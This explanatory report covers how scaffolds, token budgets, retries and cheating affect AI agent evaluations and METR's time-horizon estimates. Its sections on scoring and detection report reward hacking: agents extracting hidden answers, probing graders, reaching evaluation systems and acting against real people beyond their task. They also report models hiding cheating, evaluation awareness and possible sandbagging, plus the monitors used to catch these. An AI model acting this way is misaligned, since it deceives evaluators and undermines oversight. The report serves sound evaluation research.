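The choice of scaffold can affect scores more than the choice of model. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports HAL's comparison of SWE-Agent, a scaffold built for editing code, with a generalist scaffold on a small set of real software issues. Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of the issues in SWE-Agent and 34% in the generalist scaffold, while GPT-5 solved 46% and 12%. Each model's score differed by 34 percentage points between scaffolds, and the two models differed by 22 points within each scaffold.

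In its own comparison, METR found little difference between scaffolds. It measured the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and in Claude Code, and of GPT-5 in Triframe and in Codex. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR recalculated the horizons on many random resamples of the data. Claude Code came out ahead of ReAct in 50.7% of the resamples, which is almost a tie. Codex came out ahead of Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe may have been slightly better for GPT-5, but the difference wasn't statistically significant.

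METR gave the two products a reasonable chance. It analyzed failures mainly on tasks where they had done much worse than the default scaffolds, and it rescored runs that had failed for technical reasons. It also raised the budget for Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens in case Claude Code needed more, but this barely changed the time horizon. However, METR described its adaptations of the products as rough, it didn't try the version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had trained for Codex, and time horizons are too imprecise to rule out a modest difference between scaffolds.

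The result counters a common complaint about METR's chart. The post *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argued that much of the real-world progress of late 2025 came from Claude Code and Codex, and that METR missed it by testing models only in an inferior scaffold called Inspect. METR pointed out in the post's comments that it had tested both products. Inspect is also an open-source framework for running evaluations, made by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), rather than a scaffold in this sense. METR runs its scaffolds inside it.

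Software benchmarks help explain why HAL and METR got such different results. Hu and colleagues compared published scores for the same models in different scaffolds on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues. Moving from mini-SWE-agent to a fuller scaffold called OpenHands added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 5.5 for its successor, Claude 4 Sonnet. In their own experiments on 300 issues from the harder SWE-bench Pro, the advantage of OpenCode, another full-featured scaffold, similarly shrank from 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. Among DeepSeek models, however, the weakest gained little from OpenCode, those in the middle gained more, and the strongest scored 34.3% with it and 33.7% without. This may be because weak models can't use a complicated scaffold and strong ones don't need it.

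How much a scaffold helps also depends on the type of task. Hu and colleagues found that, on ProgramBench and another open-ended benchmark, OpenCode helped the stronger models most. Qwen3.7-Max gained 8.8 points from it on the full ProgramBench but only 2.7 on issue repair. They point out that fixing an issue follows a fairly set routine and usually involves a few files, and that models may have been trained specifically for it. A model that has already learned the routine has less to gain from a scaffold that imposes one.

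*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three open-weight models in three scaffolds on 642 repaired versions of SWE-bench Pro tasks. The gap between the best and worst scaffolds was 0.9 and 1.7 points for the two stronger models, and 7.5 points for Inkling, the weakest. The choice of scaffold explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, compared with 2.7% for the model and 32% for the task. But the two stronger models scored at least 95% in every scaffold, so there was little room for any scaffold to do better. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another.

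The large and small effects are therefore compatible. A scaffold that suits the task badly can halve a score, as HAL's generalist one did. Once the model has workable tools and enough room to use them, more features add little on well-specified tasks. Product scaffolds are also at a disadvantage in these tests because their developers built them for use with a person present. METR saw GPT-5 in Codex end runs by offering to do more work "if you want", with no user to answer. Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list to the end and then submitted a solution it had identified as poor.

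I expect this reassuring result to weaken as evaluators move to longer and more open-ended tasks, because Hu and colleagues found that strong models gained most on those tasks.

A scaffold can also change which model looks best. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) estimates how closely two scaffolds agree when ranking the same models (higher values mean closer agreement). The estimates range from 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, to 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, although the interval for the lower figure runs from almost 0 to 0.58. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) gives an example from banking rules. A small Qwen model ranked first of four when the scaffold included a reviewer, getting 93.6% of cases correct. It ranked last when it had to search for the bank's policy, getting 82.1% correct. The scaffolds' average scores across all four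 models were less than five percentage points apart.

### How the budget changes the result

Until recently, a larger token budget made little difference. AISI found that many models stopped improving early in a run because they lost track of their progress or couldn't recover from mistakes. Since November 2025, it has found that newer models can productively use 10 to 50 times more tokens on cybersecurity tasks.

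*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a wider range of tasks. The researchers ran six models from OpenAI and Anthropic in one ReAct-style scaffold on five benchmarks covering software, mathematics, medicine and expert knowledge, with five runs per task in each condition. Each run had a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens, 10 to 1,000 times the usual limits. When the record grew too long, the scaffold replaced earlier parts with a summary. An agent could submit up to 999 answers. After each submission, it was told whether the answer was correct in one condition, and only that the answer had been saved in the other. The researchers added earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity evaluations, in which the agents also learned whether they had succeeded.

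AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on the software benchmarks by about 25%. About 8% of the tasks in AISI's cybersecurity suite were solved only with 10 million tokens or more. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most where an agent can check its work, for instance by running code.

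Extra computation can also be wasted. Kapoor and colleagues found that setting models to reason harder lowered accuracy in most of their comparisons. In experiments by Dan and colleagues, the typical failed run produced 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens as the typical successful one, so an agent that is still running may be stuck.

The budget has a particular effect on time horizons because longer tasks need more tokens. Across METR's software tasks and AISI's cybersecurity tasks, the fewest tokens that any agent needed for a task rose with human time roughly as

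tokens ∝ (human time)^b, with b between 0.7 and 1.0

A task that takes a person ten times as long needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens, so a fixed token limit cuts off only the long tasks. In one AISI exercise, a simulated network attack that would take an expert about 20 hours, no model completed the attack with a budget below 30 million tokens.

AISI calculated 80% time horizons for its cybersecurity tasks at two budgets. The best models had a horizon of roughly 2 hours at 2.5 million tokens per task and about 14 hours at 50 million. The trend for models released over the past year was also about 60% steeper at the larger budget, a difference that would shorten a doubling time of eight months to five. Unlike a uniform error in the human times, a tight budget also makes the doubling time look longer than it is, because it holds back the newest models most.

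A budget limit doesn't always affect the result. Opus 4.5's time horizon barely changed when METR quadrupled the budget. Time limits can also make little difference. In tests by Dan and colleagues, 78 of Gemini 3.8 Flash's runs hit the 50-minute limit, but 65 of those still passed with the code they had at that point.

### What retries can add

An evaluator can spend a budget on one long run or on several shorter ones. How much the extra runs help depends on why the first one failed.

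Suppose an agent succeeds on half of its runs, and a perfect checker picks out a correct answer whenever there is one. If a task has a probability p of success on each independent run, the chance of at least one success in k runs is

1 − (1 − p)^k

In METR's results for GPT-5 on tasks near its time horizon, about a third of tasks were always solved, a third were never solved and a third were in between. If each task in between had a 50% chance of success per run, five runs per task would produce at least one success on about 66% of all tasks: all of the first third, none of the second and 97% of the last. If every task had a 50% chance, the overall figure would be 97%.

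| Runs per task | Every task has a 50% chance | A third always, a third never, a third half the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 58% |
| 5 | 97% | 66% |
| 20 | Over 99.9% | 67% |

The average success rate of single runs is the same in both columns, so an evaluator has to look at the results task by task to see how much retries would help. This is one reason to run each task several times. Even six failed runs can't prove that a task is out of reach. An agent with a 10% chance of success per run would fail all six 53% of the time, and it would have a 41% chance of succeeding at least once in five more tries. The true gain from retries is therefore probably a little larger than it appears in the table.

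The perfect checker is a much bigger assumption. If nobody can tell which of the five answers are correct and the agent submits one at random, the success rate goes back to 50%. A weaker checker might accept every correct answer but also one wrong answer in five. If the agent stops at the first accepted answer, five tries succeed 82% of the time on the tasks with a 50% chance, instead of 97% with a perfect checker. On the tasks the agent can never do, five tries end with an accepted wrong answer 67% of the time. Retries with a weak checker therefore produce more successes but also more wrong answers that pass as correct.

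AISI's cybersecurity results come from runs in which the agent learned whether its answer was right. That is fairly realistic for an attacker, who can usually tell whether a break-in has worked, but less so for an agent writing a report. McFadyen and colleagues found that repeated submissions helped on all five of their main benchmarks. Being told whether an answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, and on SWE-bench Pro. Splitting the budget between separate runs worked best on question-answering and worst on tasks where the agent builds something over many steps, because each new run starts from scratch.

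Changing the scaffold between tries might reveal more tasks that an agent can complete than repeating the same run would. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* reports that a different scaffold often changes which tasks an agent solves but not its overall score, so an agent may be able to solve some tasks in one scaffold that it never solves in another.

### One scaffold, the best scaffold or a curve

An evaluator who wants to compare models can run them all in one fixed scaffold. This takes few resources, is easy to repeat, and prevents a developer's work on its own product from influencing the comparison. But the scaffold may suit some models better than others. METR's preliminary measurements suggest that Opus 4.5 does better in ReAct and GPT-5 does better in Triframe. Keeping one scaffold for years is also hard. When METR moved to its larger task suite in January 2026, it left out some older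 models partly because they would have needed significant changes to the scaffold.

Using the best known scaffold for each model gives a better idea of what a determined user could achieve. METR's procedure is close to this, since it chooses a scaffold for each model on the dev set. Dan and colleagues report each score for a combination of model, reasoning effort and scaffold, rather than for the model alone. However, which scaffold is "best known" depends on how hard someone has looked. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends testing several scaffolds when the aim is to judge the model, and treating the scaffold as part of the system when the aim is to judge a product. Testing more scaffolds costs more money. According to *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026), running one agent on eight benchmarks costs a median of about $800 in fees, and the HAL benchmarks it examined had only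 two scaffolds each.

A curve of success against cost is the most informative result to report, and both AISI and HAL recommend reporting one. It shows whether an agent was still improving when the budget ran out. If it was, its score is only a lower bound. The curve can also change which agent looks preferable. On a benchmark of scientific data analysis, Kapoor and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored 30% and the smaller o4-mini scored 27% at about a fifth of the cost. Money is a better unit than tokens for such comparisons, because the most expensive model in their study cost more than 100 times as much per token as the cheapest.

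Evaluators can draw an approximate curve of performance against token budget without running the agent again at every budget. METR did this for Claude Code and Codex by taking runs with a large budget and counting any that had not finished by a given number of tokens as failures. This method probably understates performance at small budgets, because METR's agents can see how many tokens they have left, and an agent given 2 million tokens may work more quickly than one given 8 million. If the curve is still rising at the largest budget, evaluators can run the agent again with more tokens, as METR did with Opus 4.5. AISI is trying to turn this into a general rule by working out a "minimum informative budget" for each evaluation, beyond which more tokens no longer let the model solve harder tasks.

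## Running the agent and deciding what counts as success

After choosing a scaffold and a budget, METR runs the agent six independent times on each task in the test set. These runs, about 1,000 in total, would in theory take a day, but an evaluation takes at least one to two weeks because runs fail for technical reasons and people have to check the scores. Agents are sometimes marked as failing because of a problem with the test, or as succeeding when they cheated. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimated time horizon ranged from 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the agent had cheated.

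### From the first run to the final score

METR often has to restart runs because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Once the runs are complete, language models and keyword searches flag runs where the agent may have cheated, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change any scores before METR calculates the time horizon.

METR described one such review in its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model it tested in November 2025. METR received one version of the model on 4 November and another on the 7th. On 12 November it learned that a bug might have affected the second version and that it should ideally repeat its tests. It collected new results and sent OpenAI a preliminary report two days later.

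METR had GPT-5 check 385 runs for reward hacking, in which an agent scores well by exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. GPT-5 flagged 27 runs, and human reviewers confirmed 14 of them. In an earlier trial, the same monitor had caught 95% of known cases from other models. At that rate, it probably missed no more than one or two here, but it could have missed more if the tested model cheated in unfamiliar ways.

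METR rescored the 14 runs as failures. They were only about 4% of the runs that GPT-5 had read, but rescoring them lowered the 50% time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes, and the upper end of the confidence interval from 10 hours to 6. A few runs can have this much effect because a strong model's time horizon depends on a small number of long tasks, where cheating is common. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR found in early 2026 that at least 16% of apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours were illegitimate.

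### Faults that lower a score and faults that raise it

Reviewers have to check the record of the agent's actions to see whether a run succeeded or failed for the right reason, because the final score doesn't show this.

| Fault | Effect on the score | Typical sign in the record | Usual response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Broken or ambiguous task | Too low | Every run fails, or the agent needs something that the environment lacks | Repair or remove the task |
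| Exhausted budget | Too low | Runs reach the limit while the agent is still making progress | Raise the limit and run again |
| Refusal | Too low | The model declines to continue | Change the prompt or test a less restricted version |
| Faulty tools | Too low | Repeated error messages or empty outputs | Repair the tools and restart the run |
| Leaked answer | Too high | The answer appears without the work needed to find it | Replace the task or restrict internet access |
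| Loose test | Too high | Incomplete work passes | Tighten the test and rescore |
| Reward hacking | Too high | The agent searches for the answer key or interferes with the grading | Review the run and rescore it |

METR looked for broken tasks by reading failed runs from an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It found seven tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent didn't have. Excluding these tasks raised the agent's time horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR didn't adopt the higher figure as its main result, and called the procedure "highly biased" because it had looked only at failures. Removing tasks that an agent failed can only help the agent, and reviewing only failures misses tasks that were too easy to pass. GPT-5's time horizon also rose by about 28% without the seven tasks, so the comparison between the two models barely changed.

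The token budget may have limited performance in the same evaluation, because OpenAI's interface made the scaffold use more tokens per action. METR allowed 32 million tokens per run, its highest limit up to then. It found that the number of successful runs rose only modestly after 5 million tokens, so a larger budget would probably not have helped much.

Refusals are harder to interpret, because a model that declines a task may still be able to do it. In the 2023 tests, overseers edited refusals so that the run could continue. OpenAI gave METR a second, "railfree" version of GPT-5.6 Sol, presumably with fewer restrictions.

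An agent can also lose credit for following its instructions. Metavert mentions cases from January 2026 in which agents aimed for the score the task asked for and were penalised anyway. The right response is to fix the instruction or the grading, since a better agent might fail in the same way.

Leaked answers and loose tests can raise a score even without cheating. A model may reproduce a solution from its training data, or submit an incomplete program that passes because the tests don't cover the missing part. Keeping tasks private reduces the risk of leaks. Incomplete work is harder to catch, because someone has to judge whether the result is usable as a whole (holistic grading).

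### How reviewers detect cheating

Reward hacking is now a routine problem. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents regularly took deceptive or overreaching actions to complete hard tasks or appear to have completed them. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* quotes an extreme case in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80% of its attempts at one programming task, once METR had made it hard enough.

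AISI found that every model it checked tried to cheat. In its cybersecurity tests, an agent has to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters. Hacking is part of the task, so AISI counts an action as cheating only if it goes outside the task's scope or breaks an explicit rule. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* lists, as examples of cheating, searching the internet for solutions, attacking computers that weren't the target and probing the evaluation software for the answer. More capable models didn't consistently cheat more or less often than weaker ones. AISI thinks that how a developer trains a model strongly influences how often it cheats.

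Asking a model whether it cheated doesn't work well. Models in AISI's tests didn't reliably admit to it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, though some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning wasn't reliable either, because they often cheated without discussing it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites one set of results in which 72% of reward hacking episodes included an explicit justification in the model's reasoning, so a reviewer who relied on such justifications would have missed more than a quarter of the cases.

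AISI therefore uses a language model to monitor both the agent's reasoning and its actions, and people review the transcripts behind its published results. AISI isn't aware of any successful cheating left in those results, but it treats the monitor's count of cheating attempts as a lower bound because the monitor may miss some.

A broken task can also lead an agent to cheat, because there may be no honest way to pass it. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, making it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying to cheat, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage. Anyone who checked only the score would have seen an ordinary failure.

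Evaluators sometimes need to review a run before it ends. In August 2026, AISI reported that agents in a cybersecurity evaluation had taken sustained action against real people, well outside their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cybersecurity tests. By October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it had tightened its limits on internet access and begun monitoring runs as they happened.

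### GPT-5.6 Sol and three ways to score cheating

When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol on the Time Horizon 1.1 tasks in June 2026, the result depended entirely on how cheating was treated. METR detected cheating more often than for any other public model it had run in its ReAct scaffold. It defines cheating as raising a score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

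METR calculated the time horizon in three ways and endorsed none of the results as a robust measurement:

| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | None reported |

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which would give an estimate of 11.3 hours. If the cheating runs are left out instead, the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. It is that high because METR then had no runs left for several of the long tasks that were most informative about a model this strong.

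Suppose, for example, that an agent makes six runs on a short task and six on a long one. On the short task it succeeds legitimately four times, fails once and cheats once. On the long task it cheats every time, and the grading code accepts all six results.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Success rate on the short task | Success rate on the long task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 67% | 0% |
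| Leave them out | 80% | No data |
| Count them as successes | 83% | 100% |

The choice makes a modest difference on the short task, but on the long task it determines whether the agent appears to fail completely or succeed every time.

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent completes the task within the rules. It can understate the agent's ability, because an agent may cheat on a task it could have completed honestly. It can also distort comparisons between models. METR applies the same rule to every model, but a model that cheats more often has more runs counted as failures, including some on tasks it might have completed honestly.

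Excluding runs in which the agent cheated is meant to estimate how often it would succeed without cheating. This works only if cheating is unrelated to how well a run is going. Suppose an agent finds an honest solution in half its runs and cheats whenever it gets stuck. It would succeed 50% of the time without cheating, but excluding the runs in which it cheated gives a success rate of 100%. Since agents seem to cheat most on hard tasks, this method probably overstates their success rate.

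If cheating counts as success, the success rate measures how often the agent satisfies the grading code by any means. For a given task, this rate is an upper limit on the honest success rate, apart from random variation, because at best every cheating run would have been an honest success. The limit may be far too high, since an agent that can extract the answer to a 20-hour task hasn't shown that it can do 20 hours of work when there is no answer to extract. Cheating does show some skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses, which matters for security and should be tested separately.

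How to score cheating depends on what decision the results will inform. Someone who wants to let an agent work unsupervised should count cheating as failure, because a program that passes its tests without doing the task is of no use. They should also look at how often the agent cheats, since a false success is harder to notice than an ordinary failure.

When a developer is deciding whether a model is too weak to be dangerous, underestimating its abilities is riskier than overestimating them. It therefore makes sense to check first whether the result is low enough even when cheating counts as success. When METR counted reward hacking as success and removed the seven faulty tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon was about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an upper limit of 17.4 hours. METR still considered this far from concerning, so its conclusion didn't depend on how it scored the cheating.

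GPT-5.6 Sol could not pass the same check. Its figure of more than 270 hours is far outside the range METR's tasks can measure, so it can't establish either that the model was that capable or that it was safe. METR instead used benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities to conclude that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, could not fully automate AI research, and did not reach the critical level for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

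That conclusion is plausible, but a working measurement would have been stronger evidence. Past trends can't show whether a new model has departed from them, and cheating can inflate scores on other benchmarks too. OpenAI had to approve the report before publication because METR had received confidential information. METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

METR (2026) again relied partly on information from the developer when it judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. The main evidence was one task, speeding up the training of a small language model, along with Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher.

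Changing the instructions might reduce cheating, since METR thinks that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task affect how often agents cheat. Clearer rules would at least help distinguish deliberate cheating from misunderstanding. But they won't eliminate cheating. MIRI notes that agents sometimes break a rule against cheating even while referring to it in their reasoning.

### When a model suspects a test

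All three ways of scoring assume that the agent was trying to do well. An agent might instead recognise that it is in a test, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and deliberately underperform, which they call sandbagging. If a is its chance of success when it tries, and s is the share of runs in which it fails on purpose, then

observed success rate = a × (1 − s)

If an agent succeeds in 50% of its runs, its success rate when it tries is 50% if it always tries, and 62.5% if it fails on purpose in a fifth of its runs. An evaluator who doesn't know how often the agent fails on purpose can still treat an honest success as evidence of ability, but a failure is no longer good evidence that the agent can't do the task. This matters most for safety decisions, which often depend on showing that a model is unable to do something.

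By November 2025, models had shown enough awareness of being tested that METR expected GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could recognise METR's tasks fairly easily. In June 2026, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had reasoned about the test environment.

A model can also recognise that it is being tested without saying so in writing. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5, a document published with the model, Anthropic described rates of evaluation awareness as significant and "not always verbalized". For Mythos 5.2, it used interpretability tools, which examine a model's internal activity, to look for awareness that had influenced a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post by cheema (2026), reports that Anthropic found such an influence in 43% of transcripts from its behavioural audit, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

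As cheema points out, these percentages don't measure how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. A model that suspects it is being tested might behave more carefully than it would in real use, try harder, look for the grading code or hold back. Only holding back would make its measured ability too low. The true rate of awareness is also uncertain, and Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as one limitation of its safety assessment that the rate may be higher than the company believes.

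METR looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that included the model's reasoning. People read 30 of them directly. A monitor based on GPT-5 read the other 51 and flagged seven, all of which turned out to be false alarms. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples of sandbagging. If it did equally well on real ones, and the model had sandbagged in 10% of its runs, the chance of finding no case among the 51 would be

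(1 − 0.10 × 0.79)^51 ≈ 1.5%

At a rate of 5%, the chance would be about 13%. The check therefore gives some evidence against frequent sandbagging but could easily miss rare cases. It would also fail if the model sandbagged without mentioning it in its reasoning. Checks like this may become less reliable. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor seem to be weakening.

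METR had other reasons to think the model was not deliberately underperforming. The model's time horizon fitted the trend, agreed with other benchmarks and matched what OpenAI expected from the computing power used in training. OpenAI also said it had not suppressed the relevant abilities or trained the model to hide its reasoning. METR did not verify these statements independently, and acknowledged that it had no great way to rule out deliberate underperformance.

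GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating is some evidence against sandbagging on the tasks where it occurred, since an agent that exploits the grading is trying to raise its score. METR was also somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would notice more dangerous tendencies too. If a later model showed much less misbehaviour, METR could become more worried, because the model might have learned to avoid detection. An outside evaluator can't settle that question with an ordinary pre-release test, and METR says it would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

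## Turning results into a time horizon

Once reviewers have settled the scores, METR fits a curve to the agent's success rates and the human times, and reads the time horizon off the curve. The shape of the curve has a modest effect on the 50% horizon but a very large effect on horizons at reliabilities such as 99%.

### The logistic curve

METR assumes that an agent's chance of success on a task with human time t is

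p(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here h is the 50% horizon, because p is one half when t equals h. The slope b determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Each time the human time doubles, the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) shrink by a factor of e^b. If b is 0.6, that factor is about 1.8, so an agent with a two-hour horizon has a 50% chance on a two-hour task, 35% on a four-hour task and 23% on an eight-hour task.

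METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) gives 0.6 as the rough average slope for the original suite, and excludes benchmarks from its main analysis if most models have a slope below 0.25. At a slope of 0.25, human time is a very weak predictor of which tasks an agent can do. An agent with a two-hour 50% horizon would have an 80% horizon of under three minutes, yet still have a 20% chance of completing a task that takes humans 93 hours.

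METR fits the curve separately for each agent, choosing the h and b that maximise

Σ w [S ln p + (1 − S) ln(1 − p)]

The sum runs over all tasks. S is the agent's success rate on a task, p is the probability of success that the curve predicts, and w is the task's weight. For a task from a family of n similar tasks, w is 1/√n, so a family of 16 tasks counts as much as four unrelated ones. This is a compromise between treating every task as new evidence and treating every family as a single task. Dropping the weights changes the time horizons by less than 10%.

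The formula heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. It penalises one failure on a task where the curve gives a 99.9% chance of success as much as ten failures on tasks where the curve gives 50%. Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks, and these failures make the best-fitting curve shallower, because a shallower curve gives such tasks a lower chance of success. A shallower curve usually means a lower 80% horizon and a higher 50% horizon.

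An agent's 50% time horizon, the headline figure, can fall even when the agent does better on some tasks and no worse on the rest. In METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), Alexander Barry altered the data for Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

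### A worked example with GPT-5

In August 2025, METR published a 50% horizon of 137 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes. These two figures are enough to recover the whole curve. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, so at 25 minutes

b × (log₂ 137 − log₂ 25) = ln 4

The difference between the logarithms is 2.454, which means that 137 minutes is about two and a half doublings of 25 minutes. Since ln 4 is 1.386,

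b = 1.386 / 2.454 ≈ 0.565

The same curve gives GPT-5's chance of success on a task that takes a person eight hours, or 480 minutes:

log₂ 137 − log₂ 480 = −1.809

b × (−1.809) = −1.022

p(480) = 1 / (1 + e^1.022) ≈ 0.26

GPT-5 would therefore complete about 26% of its runs on eight-hour tasks, even though its time horizon was little more than two hours. The chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer, both below and above the horizon, so GPT-5 would still fail about a third of its runs on one-hour tasks.

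The formula can also be turned round to find the horizon at any reliability q:

t = h × 2^(−ln(q / (1 − q)) / b)

This is how METR gets its 80% horizons. METR does not fit a separate model for them, and the 80% figure was initially an afterthought, according to a reply to Jonas Moss's post *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*. The 80% figure depends on the slope, which depends on the results for tasks of every length. In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, and GPT-5's ratio of 5.5 is within that range.

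### What 50% means for a single task

The curve uses only the time a task takes a person. GPT-5's 50% success rate at 137 minutes is an average over tasks of that length in METR's suite, not its chance of success on every such task. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon and never succeeded on another third.

The same pattern appears across the whole dataset. Nguyen and Fithian grouped the repeated runs of each AI on each task and found that 83% of the groups were all successes or all failures. If the runs had been independent and the curve's probabilities correct for every task, only about 60% would have been.

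One attempt at a particular task is therefore very informative. Suppose again that a third of tasks always succeed, a third never do, and each remaining task has a 50% chance per run. The chance that the next run on a given task succeeds is 50% before any attempt, 83% after one success, and 17% after one failure. Someone with a specific two-hour job to delegate would learn more from having the agent try it once than from knowing that the agent has a two-hour horizon, provided they can tell whether the work is correct.

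The 80% horizon has the same limitation. It doesn't guarantee that an agent will complete each task of that length four times out of five. The agent may fail some 25-minute tasks every time.

### Confidence intervals

METR's confidence intervals show how much a time horizon might have differed with another sample of tasks and runs. METR calculates them by resampling its own data, a method called bootstrapping. It draws task families at random until it has as many as it started with, so some families appear several times and others not at all. It then draws tasks within those families and runs within those tasks in the same way, and refits the curve. Kwa and colleagues repeated this 10,000 times and used the range containing the middle 95% of the results as the confidence interval.

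If METR resampled only runs, it would treat an agent's failures on similar tasks as independent evidence and get an interval that was too narrow.

*tdko's Shortform* gives GPT-5's 95% intervals as 1 to 4.5 hours for the 50% horizon and 8 to 65 minutes for the 80% horizon. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, it revised GPT-5's 50% horizon to 214 minutes (about 3.6 hours), which is within the earlier interval.

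The width comes mainly from the small number of tasks at any given length. *how to game the metr plot* points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate of zero on tasks of two to four hours was based on only six samples, mostly from cybersecurity contests. When METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the 34 public tasks, it fell from about 12 hours to 7. Most of the difference came from the five RE-Bench tasks, where Opus 4.6 had done especially well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks.

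These errors are strongly correlated between models. If the suite includes unusually easy two-hour tasks, every model that attempts them looks better, so Kwa and colleagues are more confident in the trend than in any one model's horizon.

The intervals take the human times and the logistic curve as given, so they leave out uncertainty about either. To see how much the choice of curve mattered, Barry tried about ten alternatives on Opus 4.6. One capped success at 99.5% even on trivial tasks, since people also make occasional slips, and another simply averaged the results for tasks of similar length. Reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Most of them lowered the 50% horizon, but the estimates generally stayed within METR's interval. A logistic curve with the same slope for every model best predicted results on task families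 not used to fit it.

### Why METR doesn't report a 99% horizon

Many uses of an agent need far more than 50% or even 80% reliability. The formula gives GPT-5 a 99% horizon of 29 seconds, but METR has hardly any tasks of that length, so the figure comes almost entirely from the assumed shape of the curve.

More short tasks would help, but METR would need a great many. An agent with a true success rate of 98% would have a 40% chance of failing at most once in 100 independent runs, and so of appearing to reach 99%. The tasks would also have to be almost free of faults. If one task in a hundred is impossible because of a broken test, even a perfect agent can't score above 99%. METR adds that very short tasks are harder to design and to time people on. It expects horizons at higher reliabilities to grow at a similar rate to the 50% and 80% horizons, but their current lengths can't be worked out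 from the growth rate alone.

### A constant risk of failure

The logistic curve is a convenient way to summarise the data, and it doesn't explain why agents fail more often on longer tasks. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed an explanation. Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, suggested that an agent has a constant risk of failing for each minute that a person would need for the task. Success then declines like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

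p(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance on one day's work has a 25% chance on two days' work and about 6% on four.

One would expect this if a long task were a chain of steps that all had to succeed and the agent couldn't recover from a mistake. This also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily complete a two-day task. The agent may work as well on the second day as on the first, but the task requires both days to go well.

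Ord's formula has no slope to estimate, so one horizon determines all the others. The 80% horizon must be

h × log₂(1 / 0.8) = 0.322 × h

For GPT-5 that is about 44 minutes, compared with METR's 25. When Ord wrote the paper, the best model was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15. Its ratio of 0.25 differed from 0.322 by less than the margin of error, and by eye the exponential curves fitted METR's data about as well as the logistic ones. Ord therefore argued that the simpler exponential curve was the better starting assumption. GPT-5's ratio of 0.18 is further from 0.322.

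Taken at face value, GPT-5's two horizons imply that the risk of failure is highest early in a task. Its failure rate would have to average about 0.9% per minute of human time over the first 25 minutes, and about 0.4% per minute from then until minute 137.

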